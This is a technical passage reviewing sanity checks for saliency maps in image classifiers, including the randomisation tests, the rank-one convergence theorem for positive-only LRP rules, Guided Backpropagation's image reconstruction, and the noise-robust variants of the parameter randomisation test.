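Adebayo and colleagues also proposed a test that randomises the training data. They shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trained networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorising, and their accuracy on new images was at chance. The researchers compared these networks' maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, while Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit. One reviewer questioned the premise, arguing that the features that help a network recognise an image may also help it memorise the image.

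### How the two randomisation tests differ

| | Random-logit test | Parameter randomisation test |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The class | The weights |
| What stays fixed | Photograph, weights, method | Photograph, class, architecture, method |
| Maps per photograph | 2 | 18 for the full cascade on Inception v3, or 2 if all weights change at once |
| Requirements | At least two outputs | Permission to overwrite the weights |

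Neither test needs training, unlike the one with shuffled labels. The random-logit test takes less computation than a full cascade and also works on a model that the researcher can't alter, provided that the explanation method does too. But it can't be used on a network with a single output, such as Adebayo and colleagues' network for estimating a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The parameter randomisation test works on such networks unchanged. Its smooth version takes by far the most computation, because 50 noisy copies at each of 18 stages require 900 maps per photograph.

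For the gradient method, the first step of the cascade is nearly the same as the random-logit test. Both replace the last-layer weights $w_c$ in the gradient $J^\top w_c$ and leave $J$, which covers the layers below, unchanged. The random-logit test uses the weights of another class, while the cascade's first step uses random numbers. The main difference is that another class's trained weights may share real evidence with $w_c$, whereas random weights do so only by accident.

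This makes it less surprising that Sixt and colleagues found the same two groups of methods with both tests. A method whose map barely depends on the last layer will fail both the random-logit test and the start of the cascade, so the two results don't independently confirm each other. The later steps of the cascade add more information because they also change $J$.

The tests can still disagree. Suppose a programming error makes a toolkit explain the highest-scoring class regardless of which class the user requests. The map depends on the weights, so it changes when they are randomised, and the toolkit passes the parameter randomisation test. But it fails the random-logit test, because its maps for "Persian cat" and "teapot" are identical.

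The reverse case is a method that ignores the network and returns a fixed pattern of noise for each class. The maps for "Persian cat" and "teapot" are unrelated, so the method passes the random-logit test. Randomising the weights does not change the maps, so the method gets the worst possible score, 1, on the parameter randomisation test. An edge detector fails both tests because its output depends only on the image.

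### Recent uses of the test

Researchers now often run the parameter randomisation test as one of several checks on a new method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascade to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. After randomisation, the maps had low similarity to the originals, though the similarity was higher by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but low similarity is not enough to establish this.

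Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, apply the test to explanations based on the parts of an object. Their classifier divides the object into up to six parts, such as a bird's wing or breast, and processes each one separately. It compares each part, and each pair of parts, with a learned prototype for every class. The scores for a class add up to its logit. The explanation lists how much each part and pair contributed to the predicted class, relative to the average for the next three classes. The test therefore compares at most 21 numbers per image instead of thousands of pixels.

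Tomczyk and colleagues first replaced the prototypes with random ones and then also re-initialised the last four of the network's 40 blocks, the only blocks they had fine-tuned. They measured the effect on 200 test images of birds and 200 of aircraft.

| Model | Rank correlation, birds | Accuracy, birds | Rank correlation, aircraft | Accuracy, aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1.00 | 92.0% | 1.00 | 91.6% |
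| Random prototypes | 0.00 | 1.5% | 0.00 | 1.5% |
| Random prototypes and last blocks | −0.05 | 1.5% | 0.01 | 0.5% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5% on the 200 bird species and 1% on the 100 types of aircraft. Reporting accuracy next to the correlation confirms that the randomisation destroyed the classifier. Otherwise, the correlation could be high because the network still worked.

However, the classifier could hardly have failed this test. Each contribution is calculated directly from a prototype, so random prototypes will give unrelated contributions unless the code has an error. The other 36 blocks and the separate step that finds the parts also kept their trained weights. A user would see the same outlines of wings and breasts as before, with different numbers attached.

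Tomczyk and colleagues ran a more informative experiment in which they removed parts from the bird images and measured the effect on the output. The rank correlation between a part's stated contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the competing methods.

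## Why some methods ignore the chosen class and the last layers

Methods such as LRP-α1β0 fail both the random-logit test and the early steps of the parameter randomisation test because they pass only positive quantities down through the network, and each layer mixes these quantities until the result hardly depends on the starting point. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, which has more to do with averaging over many filters.

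### Passing down positive contributions only

Under the z⁺-rule, each unit in the layer below receives a share of the relevance in proportion to its positive contribution. If $h_i$ is the activation of lower unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight to upper unit $j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{[h_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [h_k w_{kj}]^+}\, R_j.$$

Here $R$ stands for relevance, and $[a]^+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

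LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop all use this rule, though they have different origins. Deep Taylor Decomposition approximates each unit by a Taylor expansion and, according to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), gives the same results as LRP-α1β0 in ReLU networks. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) based Excitation Backprop on a model of human visual attention. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that the method is equivalent to using LRP-α1β0 in every layer.

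Practitioners had a reason to choose LRP-α1β0. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), it was more stable on GoogleNet than LRP-α2β1, which also counts negative contributions. LRP-α2β1 worked well on a shallower network.

The two-layer network from the cascade example shows what the rule leaves out. Its hidden units have weights (3, 1, −2, 0) and (−1, 2, 0, 3), and the logit is twice the first unit's output minus the second's. For the input (1, 4, −1, −1), the features contribute 3, 4, 2 and 0 to the first unit, and −1, 8, 0 and −3 to the second. The units output 9 and 4, so the logit is 2 × 9 − 4 = 14.

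The second unit lowers the logit, so the z⁺-rule gives all 14 to the first unit. It divides the 14 among the features in the ratio 3 : 4 : 2 : 0, or about (4.7, 6.2, 3.1, 0). Gradient times input gives (7, 0, 4, 3), which also adds up to 14. The two methods disagree most about the second feature. A small increase in it raises both hidden units, and their effects on the logit cancel exactly, but the z⁺-rule ignores the cancellation and ranks this feature first.

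The shares that the hidden units pass to the features form a matrix with one column per hidden unit:

$$Z_1^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 3/9 & 0 \\ 4/9 & 1 \\ 2/9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No entry is negative and each column adds up to 1. Every layer of a deeper network has a matrix like this, so the map for class $k$ is

$$R = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, (z_k e_k),$$

where $z_k$ is the logit and $e_k$ is a vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The choice of class affects only this last factor.

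Zhang and colleagues describe the same calculation as a random walk. The walk starts at the output for the chosen class and moves down one layer at a time, following only positive connections, with the shares as probabilities. The map gives the probability that the walk reaches each place. If walks from different classes keep passing through the same units, where a walk ends depends less and less on where it started.

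### The rank-one theorem

Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of non-negative matrices lose almost all information about the starting vector. Take a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, A_3, \ldots$ whose sizes stay bounded and which converges to a limit. Suppose that no column of the limit is zero and that no two of its columns are orthogonal. Then the product converges to a matrix of rank one:

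$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots = c\,\gamma^\top.$$

Every column of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same vector, here $c$. Mathematicians had already proved a similar result for square matrices.

Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row has a positive entry in both, which means that the two upper units share no lower unit. Relevance from two such units would not mix in that layer.

Geometrically, the columns of $A_1$ are arrows from the origin with no negative coordinates, and they span a cone. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is a sum of these arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. Multiplying by $A_3$ gives columns inside the new, narrower cone, and so on. Sixt and colleagues prove that the widest angle between any two columns never grows. Outside the excluded cases it shrinks to zero, so the cone narrows to a single line.

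Now multiply the rank-one matrix by any starting vector $v$:

$$(c\,\gamma^\top)\,v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c.$$

The bracketed term on the right is a single number, so the starting vector can change the length and sign of the result, but the pattern is always $c$. Normalising the maps removes the difference in length. The sign can change because a random output layer may produce a negative logit, which would explain why randomising the last layer sometimes did little more than flip an LRP map.

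Both tests act on the right-hand end of the product. The random-logit test replaces $e_k$, and the first steps of the cascade replace the last layers' matrices. The vector $c$ depends mainly on the layers near the input, so the map changes little until the cascade reaches them.

### An example with two classes

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

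It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite directions. Suppose that two classes start from the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that every layer has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 2/3) | 0.80 |
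| 2 | (5/9, 4/9) | (4/9, 5/9) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14/27, 13/27) | (13/27, 14/27) | 0.997 |

Each layer divides the difference between the two vectors by three, and both approach (½, ½).

A matrix with a negative entry can behave differently. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 2) sends the two starting vectors to (2, 1) and (−1, 2), then to (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and then to (2, 11) and (−11, 2). This matrix only rotates vectors and stretches them all equally, so each pair is perpendicular and the two classes remain as distinct after three layers as at the start.

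Negative entries don't guarantee this, however. A matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) turns the vectors into (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of −0.8. Multiplying by it again gives (5, −4) and (−4, 5), with a similarity of −0.976. The vectors approach opposite directions, so eventually the class can only reverse the sign of the map. Negative relevance has to enter in a way that keeps the vectors from converging to the same line.

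### How far real networks converge

The theorem concerns an infinite product, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. To test whether that is enough for convergence, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with sizes like those in VGG-16. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns agreed up to rounding error.

Dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit below, meet the theorem's conditions. In a 1×1 convolution, however, units at different positions share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal and relevance converges only within each position. Larger filters overlap, so they mix relevance between neighbouring positions, but more slowly than a dense layer does. In ResNet-50, the last group of convolutional layers works on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3×3 filters are enough to mix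 relevance across most of the image.

Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect in trained networks, using a metric they call cosine similarity convergence (CSC). They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with a vector of random Gaussian numbers and ran the rest of the backward pass as usual. They then repeated this with a second random vector and computed the cosine similarity between the two results at each earlier layer. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a similarity close to 1 at an earlier layer means that the backward pass has removed the difference between them. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images.

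All the methods except LRP-z and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although one LRP variant converged less strongly on VGG-16. LRP-z, the simplest LRP rule, divides relevance in proportion to all contributions, positive and negative. For LRP-α1β0, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

LRP-α5β4 converged less on VGG-16, but it produced noisier maps, and it still converged considerably on ResNet-50. The two numbers in the name are the weights on positive and negative contributions, and they always differ by 1. The commonly used LRP-α2β1 also converged, so counting some negative contributions was not enough to prevent convergence.

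In convolutional layers, CSC compares the vectors separately at each position. A value near 1 therefore means the mix of channels at each position no longer depends on the start, but the start could still make some regions of the map brighter than others. The random-logit scores rule this out for LRP-α1β0 because they compare whole maps.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution also converged, although the theorem does not cover them. PatternNet replaces each unit's weights with an estimate of the signal the unit detects, computed by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. This multiplication pulls all the units' vectors towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution must converge, and they based their explanation on a single set of patterns.

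### An earlier explanation

Class-insensitive LRP maps had been reported before 2020. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) used LRP to explain the top three predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogleNet, and then ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. The maps for each image were almost identical across classes. For a picture with a zebra and an elephant, the map for either class highlighted both animals.

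One proposed cause of this insensitivity to the chosen class is the network's ReLUs and max-pooling layers. A ReLU that outputs zero passes no relevance down, and a max-pooling layer sends relevance only to the unit with the largest value. The forward pass determines which ReLUs output zero and which units have the largest values, so the same units receive relevance whichever class the user picks.

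This argument shows that the maps have zeros in the same places, but not that their other values are similar. Sixt and colleagues reject the explanation. Ordinary gradients pass through the same ReLUs and max-pooling layers, yet gradient maps change with the class. LRP-z has the same restrictions and did not converge.

### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but in its rule for linear layers the two kinds feed into each other. For units whose activation is higher than in the reference run, the positive relevance is

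$$R_l^{+} = (W^+)^\top R_{l+1}^{+} + (W^-)^\top R_{l+1}^{-},$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative weights. Negative relevance passing through a negative weight becomes positive, and a similar rule applies to the negative relevance.

To check that this exchange was responsible, Sixt and colleagues removed it. In their altered version, positive relevance passes only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights, which leaves two separate chains. The positive chain is a product of non-negative matrices, so the theorem applies. The matrices in the negative chain are non-positive, but the product of any two is non-negative, so this chain also converges.

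The altered DeepLIFT converged as the theorem predicts, and was among the fastest methods to do so. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between DeepLIFT and LRP, because only one part of the method changed, whereas DeepLIFT and LRP differ in many ways. On ResNet-50, numerical errors spoiled the measurement for the layers nearest the input.

### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

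Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero, so its backward pass is not a fixed product of matrices and the rank-one theorem does not apply. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the method approximately reconstructs the input image.

They started with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer of $N$ random filters, a ReLU after each, and a dense output layer. Consider a single patch $y$ of the image. Filter $i$ has weights $w_i$, and its output at this patch feeds into the logit for class $k$ with weight $V_{ik}$. Apart from a scaling factor, the patch contributes this to the map:

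$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [V_{ik}]^+\, w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0].$$

The last factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. Random Gaussian filters point in all directions, and those that respond are the half that point towards $y$ rather than away from it. When one averages them, their sideways parts cancel and the result points along $y$. With many filters the sum is therefore close to

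$$\frac{s^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the weights. This is the patch itself, rescaled. The class enters only through $V_{ik}$, and the average positive part of these weights is the same for every class. Putting all the patches together gives something close to the original image.

The ordinary gradient also keeps the negative $V_{ik}$. Positive and negative weights then cancel on average, leaving noise that depends on the particular weights.

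The approximation needs more filters for larger patches. Nie and colleagues estimate that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours needs at most about a thousand filters for an error below 0.1. A dense layer's patch is the whole image, so it would need far more. In their experiments, a random dense network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters, even though they had shrunk the image for the dense network.

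In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so patches without edges tend to disappear, and later layers remove more. Much of the background is therefore missing from the map, which can make it look like a sensible explanation.

For the trained case, Nie and colleagues rely on an approximation. They plotted the weights into two units of VGG-16's first dense layer and found similar distributions, from which they infer that all the units in this layer send back nearly the same picture. If so, the class only determines how to average these pictures. The plots alone are weak evidence for this, because two units can have the same distribution of weights but assign those weights to different inputs.

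Their experiments support the conclusion more directly. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation, in both a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map considerably but hardly affected the Guided Backpropagation map.

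In a further experiment, they randomised parts of VGG-16. When the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the Guided Backpropagation map was almost the same whether the dense layers were trained or random. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry, while randomising only a late one left it clean. This agrees with the corrected result of Adebayo and colleagues.

### Proposed remedies

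Researchers have tried to make the z⁺-rule more sensitive to the chosen class by changing the rule in some layers or by subtracting one map from another. Sixt and colleagues examined three of these proposals and concluded that none removes the underlying convergence.

**Composite LRP** uses LRP-z in the dense layers at the top of the network and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers below. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* describes it as a suggested best practice for deep convolutional networks. On VGG-16, randomising the last layers changes the maps, but according to Sixt and colleagues, the dense layers only make whole regions brighter or dimmer. Convergence begins where the αβ rule begins, so the fine details within each region stay the same. In ResNet-50, the composite rule doesn't prevent convergence across the whole image, because the last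 convolutional layers mix relevance over their small grid.

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP as a remedy. It makes one map for the target class and another for its opposite, subtracts the second from the first and sets negative values to zero. The opposite of "zebra" can be either all the other classes, with the zebra's logit spread evenly over them, or a virtual class whose last-layer weights are those for "zebra" with the sign reversed. For the picture with both a zebra and an elephant, the map for each class now highlighted the correct animal.

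Sixt and colleagues reply that the two maps are still almost identical before the subtraction, so only a tiny remainder is left. In the example with two classes, the vectors after three layers are (14/27, 13/27) and (13/27, 14/27), and subtracting one from the other gives (1/27, −1/27). This remainder still distinguishes the classes perfectly, which may be why contrastive maps can look right. But it shrinks by a factor of three per layer, and after 16 layers it would be about 0.00000002, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to preserve.

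Gu and colleagues also tested their maps by covering a 9×9 patch of pixels at each map's highest point and measuring how far the output for the correct class fell.

| Method | Drop, AlexNet | Drop, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
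| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrastive LRP beat LRP on both networks, but Guided Backpropagation came first on VGG-16 even though it ignores the chosen class. The experiment tested explanations of only the correct class, usually for photographs of one main object, so it provides little evidence about whether a method can tell classes apart.

Another objection is that the penalty is spread evenly across the other classes. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example where the penalties from two other classes reduce a hidden unit's relevance to zero, so the method assigns relevance to the wrong input. The paper's alternative starts from the gradient of the softmax, which penalises stronger competing classes more. This changes only the starting vector, so a fully converged chain would remove its effect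 too.

Contrastive Excitation Backprop computes the shares at the last layer twice, once with the real weights and once with their signs reversed, and passes the difference down. In Zhang and colleagues' GoogleNet example, the plain map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra, and the contrastive map picked out the elephant much better.

Sixt and colleagues accept that taking the difference increases class sensitivity, because the result contains negative entries. But the layers below still use the z⁺-rule, and with more dense layers the maps would become class-insensitive again. Zhang and colleagues' method may also succeed partly because it can stop at an intermediate convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels, which leaves fewer matrices to multiply.

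A more thorough solution is to use a rule that keeps negative contributions throughout. Sixt and colleagues suggest passing down negative relevance as DeepLIFT does. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) offers some evidence for other LRP rules, from artificial graphs in which the researchers knew which nodes were important. It compares the αβ and z⁺ rules with LRP-ε, which is LRP-z with a small constant to avoid division by zero, and LRP-γ, which gives positive contributions extra weight without discarding negative ones. When the signal had a clear structure, LRP-ε and LRP-γ always ranked an important node first and put about 93% to 98% of the relevance on important nodes, more than the other two rules did. When the signal was very sparse, all the rules did badly, ranking an important node first only 27% to 33% of the time.

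### The same problem in SplitLRP

A method published in 2026 shows how easily the problem can return. *Hidden Monotonicity* splits a trained ReLU network into two networks, $g$ and $h$, whose weights are all non-negative and whose difference $g - h$ equals the original output. The construction rests on the identity

$$\max(a - b,\ 0) = \max(a, b) - b.$$

SplitLRP applies LRP-ε to the split network. LRP-ε normally passes down negative contributions, but with non-negative weights a contribution can be negative only if an activation is negative. When no activation is negative, LRP-ε works like the z⁺-rule.

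The paper randomises the last three layers of VGG-16 and compares the explanation maps from before and after, using images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. The ranges in the table cover different settings of the same method. SplitGrad and SplitCAM use the same split network but take gradients. They also subtract an offset at each layer to keep the numbers from growing too large.

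| Method | HOG | Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.994–0.998 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.446–0.562 |
| SplitGrad | 0.677–0.795 | 0.149–0.711 | 0.091–0.306 |
| SplitCAM | 0.724–0.804 | 0.096–0.729 | 0.148–0.319 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |

Randomisation left the pixel ranking in SplitLRP maps almost unchanged. Only SSIM showed a clear difference, presumably because the maps' scale had changed, one of the two changes a rank-one matrix allows. On SSIM alone, DeepLIFT would appear to be the least sensitive of the five methods.

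The paper attributes the result to exploding gradients. Products of non-negative weights grow very large in a deep network, and the paper argues that this makes changes in the last layers insignificant. But it also points out that LRP normalises relevance at every layer, so the total stays fixed. Large numbers alone would therefore not make the maps alike. The rank-one theorem explains the result more directly, since the relevance vectors can align even if their total never changes. The theorem also fits the finding that SplitLRP was least insensitive when the backward pass stopped at layer 26, the setting closest to the output, where relevance had passed through the fewest matrices.

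### When a class-insensitive map is enough

A converged map still depends on the image and the early layers, so it can show where those layers detect features. This is why Sixt and colleagues accept such maps for the Alzheimer's scans. They also note that convergence may be desirable in PatternNet, which is meant to recover the signal in the data.

Finding the main object in a photograph is a similar task. When SplitLRP stopped at layer 26, the brightest pixel of its map fell inside the labelled object in 87% of the VGG-16 test images, compared with 68% for LRP-γ at the input layer. But in the picture with the zebra and the elephant, a map that highlights both animals can't show which one led the network to its answer.

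## Why passing does not show that an explanation is faithful

An explainer can pass both randomisation tests without using the model at all. For example, an explainer that fills each map with fresh random numbers produces unrelated maps for "Persian cat" and "teapot", and for the trained and the randomised network. It therefore scores about 0 on both tests, which counts as excellent. The edge detector also ignores the model, but its map never changes, so it scores 1 on both tests, the worst possible result.

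Unlike the random map, the edge detector's map at least shows where the outlines in the photograph are. The random generator's score also depends on whether its random seed is fixed. With a fixed seed, every run would produce the same numbers and the generator would score 1 instead of 0, but its maps would be just as uninformative.

### How close to zero random maps score

Take two maps with $D$ pixels each, and suppose that one of them consists of independent random numbers. Its ranking is then equally likely to be any of the possible orders, whatever the other map looks like. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the ranks of pixel $i$ in the two maps, minus the average rank. Without ties, both maps contain the same set of ranks, so the Spearman correlation is

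$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

Averaged over all the possible orders, each $b_i$ is 0, so the expected correlation is 0 too. The variance of the numerator is $(\sum_i a_i^2)^2/(D-1)$, which gives

$$\text{SD}(\rho) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D-1}}.$$

For a map of 224 by 224 pixels, this is the 0.004 mentioned earlier. About 95% of random maps will score between −0.009 and 0.009, which is closer to zero than most real explanation methods score.

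Scores for coarse maps vary more. If two random maps each consist of 7 by 7 large blocks, like an enlarged Grad-CAM map, they have only 49 independent values each, and the standard deviation of the score is 0.14. A score of 0.2 for one photograph could easily be due to chance.

### Noise lowers the score

Binder and colleagues proved a related result for SSIM. Suppose that the means of two patches are fixed and that their covariance is not negative. The expected absolute SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for maps of independent noise. In the notation of the SSIM formula, this minimum is at most

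$$\frac{c_2}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}.$$

In the proof, the first factor of the formula depends only on the means, which are fixed, and the second shrinks as the covariance falls to zero. For uniform noise between −1 and 1, with the usual setting of $c_2$, the bound is about 0.005.

Changing the measure doesn't help much. Binder and colleagues proved the same for Spearman correlation, and they also considered the mean squared difference between maps, for which a high value is the desired result. If both maps have a mean squared value of 1, then

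$$E[(A-B)^2] = 2 - 2E[AB].$$

The difference measure is 0 for identical maps and 2 for unrelated maps whose values average zero. Binder and colleagues found that gradient and Integrated Gradients maps scored close to 2 after randomisation, and took this as a possible sign of noise. But a noise-free map would also score 2 if its pattern changed completely, so a score near 2 is not enough to show that a map is noisy.

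A simple model shows why. Treat each map as a pattern plus independent noise, and let the noise have $v$ times the variance of the pattern. If the trained network's pattern and the randomised network's pattern have correlation $r$, the correlation between the two maps is

$$\frac{r}{1+v}.$$

A score of 0.5 could come from a noise-free pattern that changed considerably ($r$ = 0.5, $v$ = 0) or from an unchanged pattern with noise of equal variance added ($r$ = 1, $v$ = 1). A developer could lower a method's score from 0.9 to 0.09 by adding noise with nine times the variance of the map. This would make the maps worse, but the method would now pass.

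For this reason, Binder and colleagues object to using the parameter randomisation test to rank methods. They also warn against using it to tune a method's settings, because this may select those that produce the noisiest maps.

### Why gradients in deep networks are noisy

Gradient maps can be noisy even when no one adds noise to them. In a ReLU network, the gradient depends on which units are switched on, and a small change to the input switches some on and others off, making the gradient jump. A deep network has so many of these jumps that the gradients at two nearby inputs can be almost unrelated. This is called gradient shattering. Binder and colleagues cite 2017 work by Balduzzi and colleagues, which found that gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise.

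Suppose a logit depends on one feature, and its slope alternates between 11 and −9 every 0.01 units, so the logit rises at an average rate of 1 over a longer stretch. New weights would move the switching points, so the gradient at a given point could change from 11 to −9 even if the average rate stayed the same.

Gradient times input has the same noise. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad have less of it because they average over many gradients. Guided Backpropagation and LRP-α1β0 produce much cleaner maps, and noise does little to help them pass the tests.

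Unlike the generator's random numbers, the gradient follows exactly from the weights, and it correctly describes how the logit responds to a very small change in each pixel. If the gradient map changes after randomisation, the weights caused the change. But we can't tell from the score how much of the change is in the broad pattern, which matters most to someone asking which part of the photograph the network used.

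### Occlusion gives a different ranking

If noise affects the scores this much, the test should disagree with other measures of faithfulness. Binder and colleagues checked this on three ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), using the first 1,000 validation images.

They compared the top-down cascade with an occlusion test, which changes the photograph instead of the network. In each photograph, they found the patch with the highest average attribution, replaced it with the same patch from a blurred copy, and repeated this for the 30 highest-scoring patches. If the map is good, the network's softmax score for the class should fall quickly. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered photograph looks less unnatural than one with random patches. The larger of their two patch sizes was 15 by 15 pixels, so 30 patches cover at most 13% of a 224 by 224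 photograph.

The gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did better than Guided Backpropagation on the randomisation test, but substantially worse than Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP on the occlusion test. Binder and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests' results to noise and to structure that the lower layers preserve when only the top layers are random.

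The occlusion result doesn't establish that Guided Backpropagation is faithful either. Like the occlusion experiment by Gu and colleagues, the test can't detect a method that highlights the main object whichever class the user picks, unless the researchers also generate explanations for other classes in photographs with several objects.

Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible photographs, and that altering the photographs differently would give different scores. But occlusion tests the network that people will use, rather than one with random weights that nobody would deploy. Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, which did well in their comparison. However, the argument about noise is mathematical, so it does not depend on who makes it, and Guided Backpropagation, which also did well, came from other researchers.

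### The smooth version: averaging away the noise

Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, presented two repairs at a workshop, and returned to them in 2024 in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first repair, which they call Smooth MPRT (for model parameter randomisation test), is the smooth version described earlier. With $N$ noisy copies of the input, it is

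$$\Psi_{\text{smooth}} = \text{sim}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x+\eta_i, f, y),\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x+\eta_i, \hat{f}, y)\right).$$

Here $\eta_i$ is Gaussian noise, $\hat{f}$ is the network with some or all of its weights randomised, and sim is a similarity measure such as SSIM.

In the function with alternating slopes, averaging the gradient over many nearby points would give about 1, the rate at which the logit rises overall. In the model of pattern plus noise, averaging over $N$ copies divides the noise variance by $N$ if the noise is independent across copies and the pattern stays the same. The correlation then becomes $r/(1 + v/N)$.

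| What the maps contain | One map each | Average of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pattern, no noise | 1 | 1 |
| Unchanged pattern, equal noise | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Unchanged pattern, nine times as much noise | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Half-changed pattern ($r$ = 0.5), no noise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noise only | 0 | 0 |

Averaging separates the two explanations for a score of 0.5, but it makes no difference to a map that consists only of noise.

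Hedström, Weber and colleagues tested this version on seven explanation methods with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They randomised the layers from the input upwards. They tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies, and the scores changed little beyond 50.

The noise argument predicts the earlier result that averaging sharply raised the scores of gradient-based methods but not those of Guided Backpropagation. The scores of LRP with the z⁺-rule barely changed either. In the original test, noise had hidden some of the similarity between the gradient maps of the trained and randomised networks.

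However, noise does not seem to be the main reason methods differ. On ResNet-18, averaging reduced the largest gap in SSIM between methods only from about 0.50 to 0.46. About nine-tenths of the gap also remained on VGG-16. Methods that ignore the last layers for the reasons given by the rank-one theorem would differ from the gradient even if every map were perfectly smooth.

Averaging also changes which method the researcher is grading. The average of gradient maps over noisy copies of the input is the SmoothGrad map, so the smooth version of the test effectively evaluates SmoothGrad, although the user asked about the gradient. Hedström, Weber and colleagues accept that noisiness may be a real property of a method and that removing it before grading may give unrepresentative scores. Someone who looks at the raw gradient map needs to know how noisy it is.

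### The efficient version: measuring complexity

The second repair, Efficient MPRT, is the efficient version described earlier. Its score is the rise in a map's histogram entropy after full randomisation, divided by the original entropy. With $B$ bins, and $p_b$ for the share of pixels in bin $b$, the entropy of a map $e$ is

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \ln p_b.$$

The entropy is 0 if all the values fall in one bin, and reaches its maximum, $\ln B$, if they are spread evenly over all $B$ bins. Hedström, Weber and colleagues used 100 bins, so the maximum was about 4.61.

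A trained classifier usually puts most of its probability on a few classes, while a random one spreads it more widely, so randomising the parameters raises the entropy of the output. By this reasoning, a faithful map should also become more disorderly.

The researchers compared ten explanation methods, with random maps as a control. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on 300 ImageNet photographs, and a small network called LeNet on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Even when the whole network was randomised, no method's maps were as disorderly as the control maps, and no method closely followed the entropy of the network's output.

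The ranking of methods changed considerably. Guided Backpropagation ranked below the gradient and SmoothGrad in 2018, but above the gradient-based methods on the efficient version of the test.

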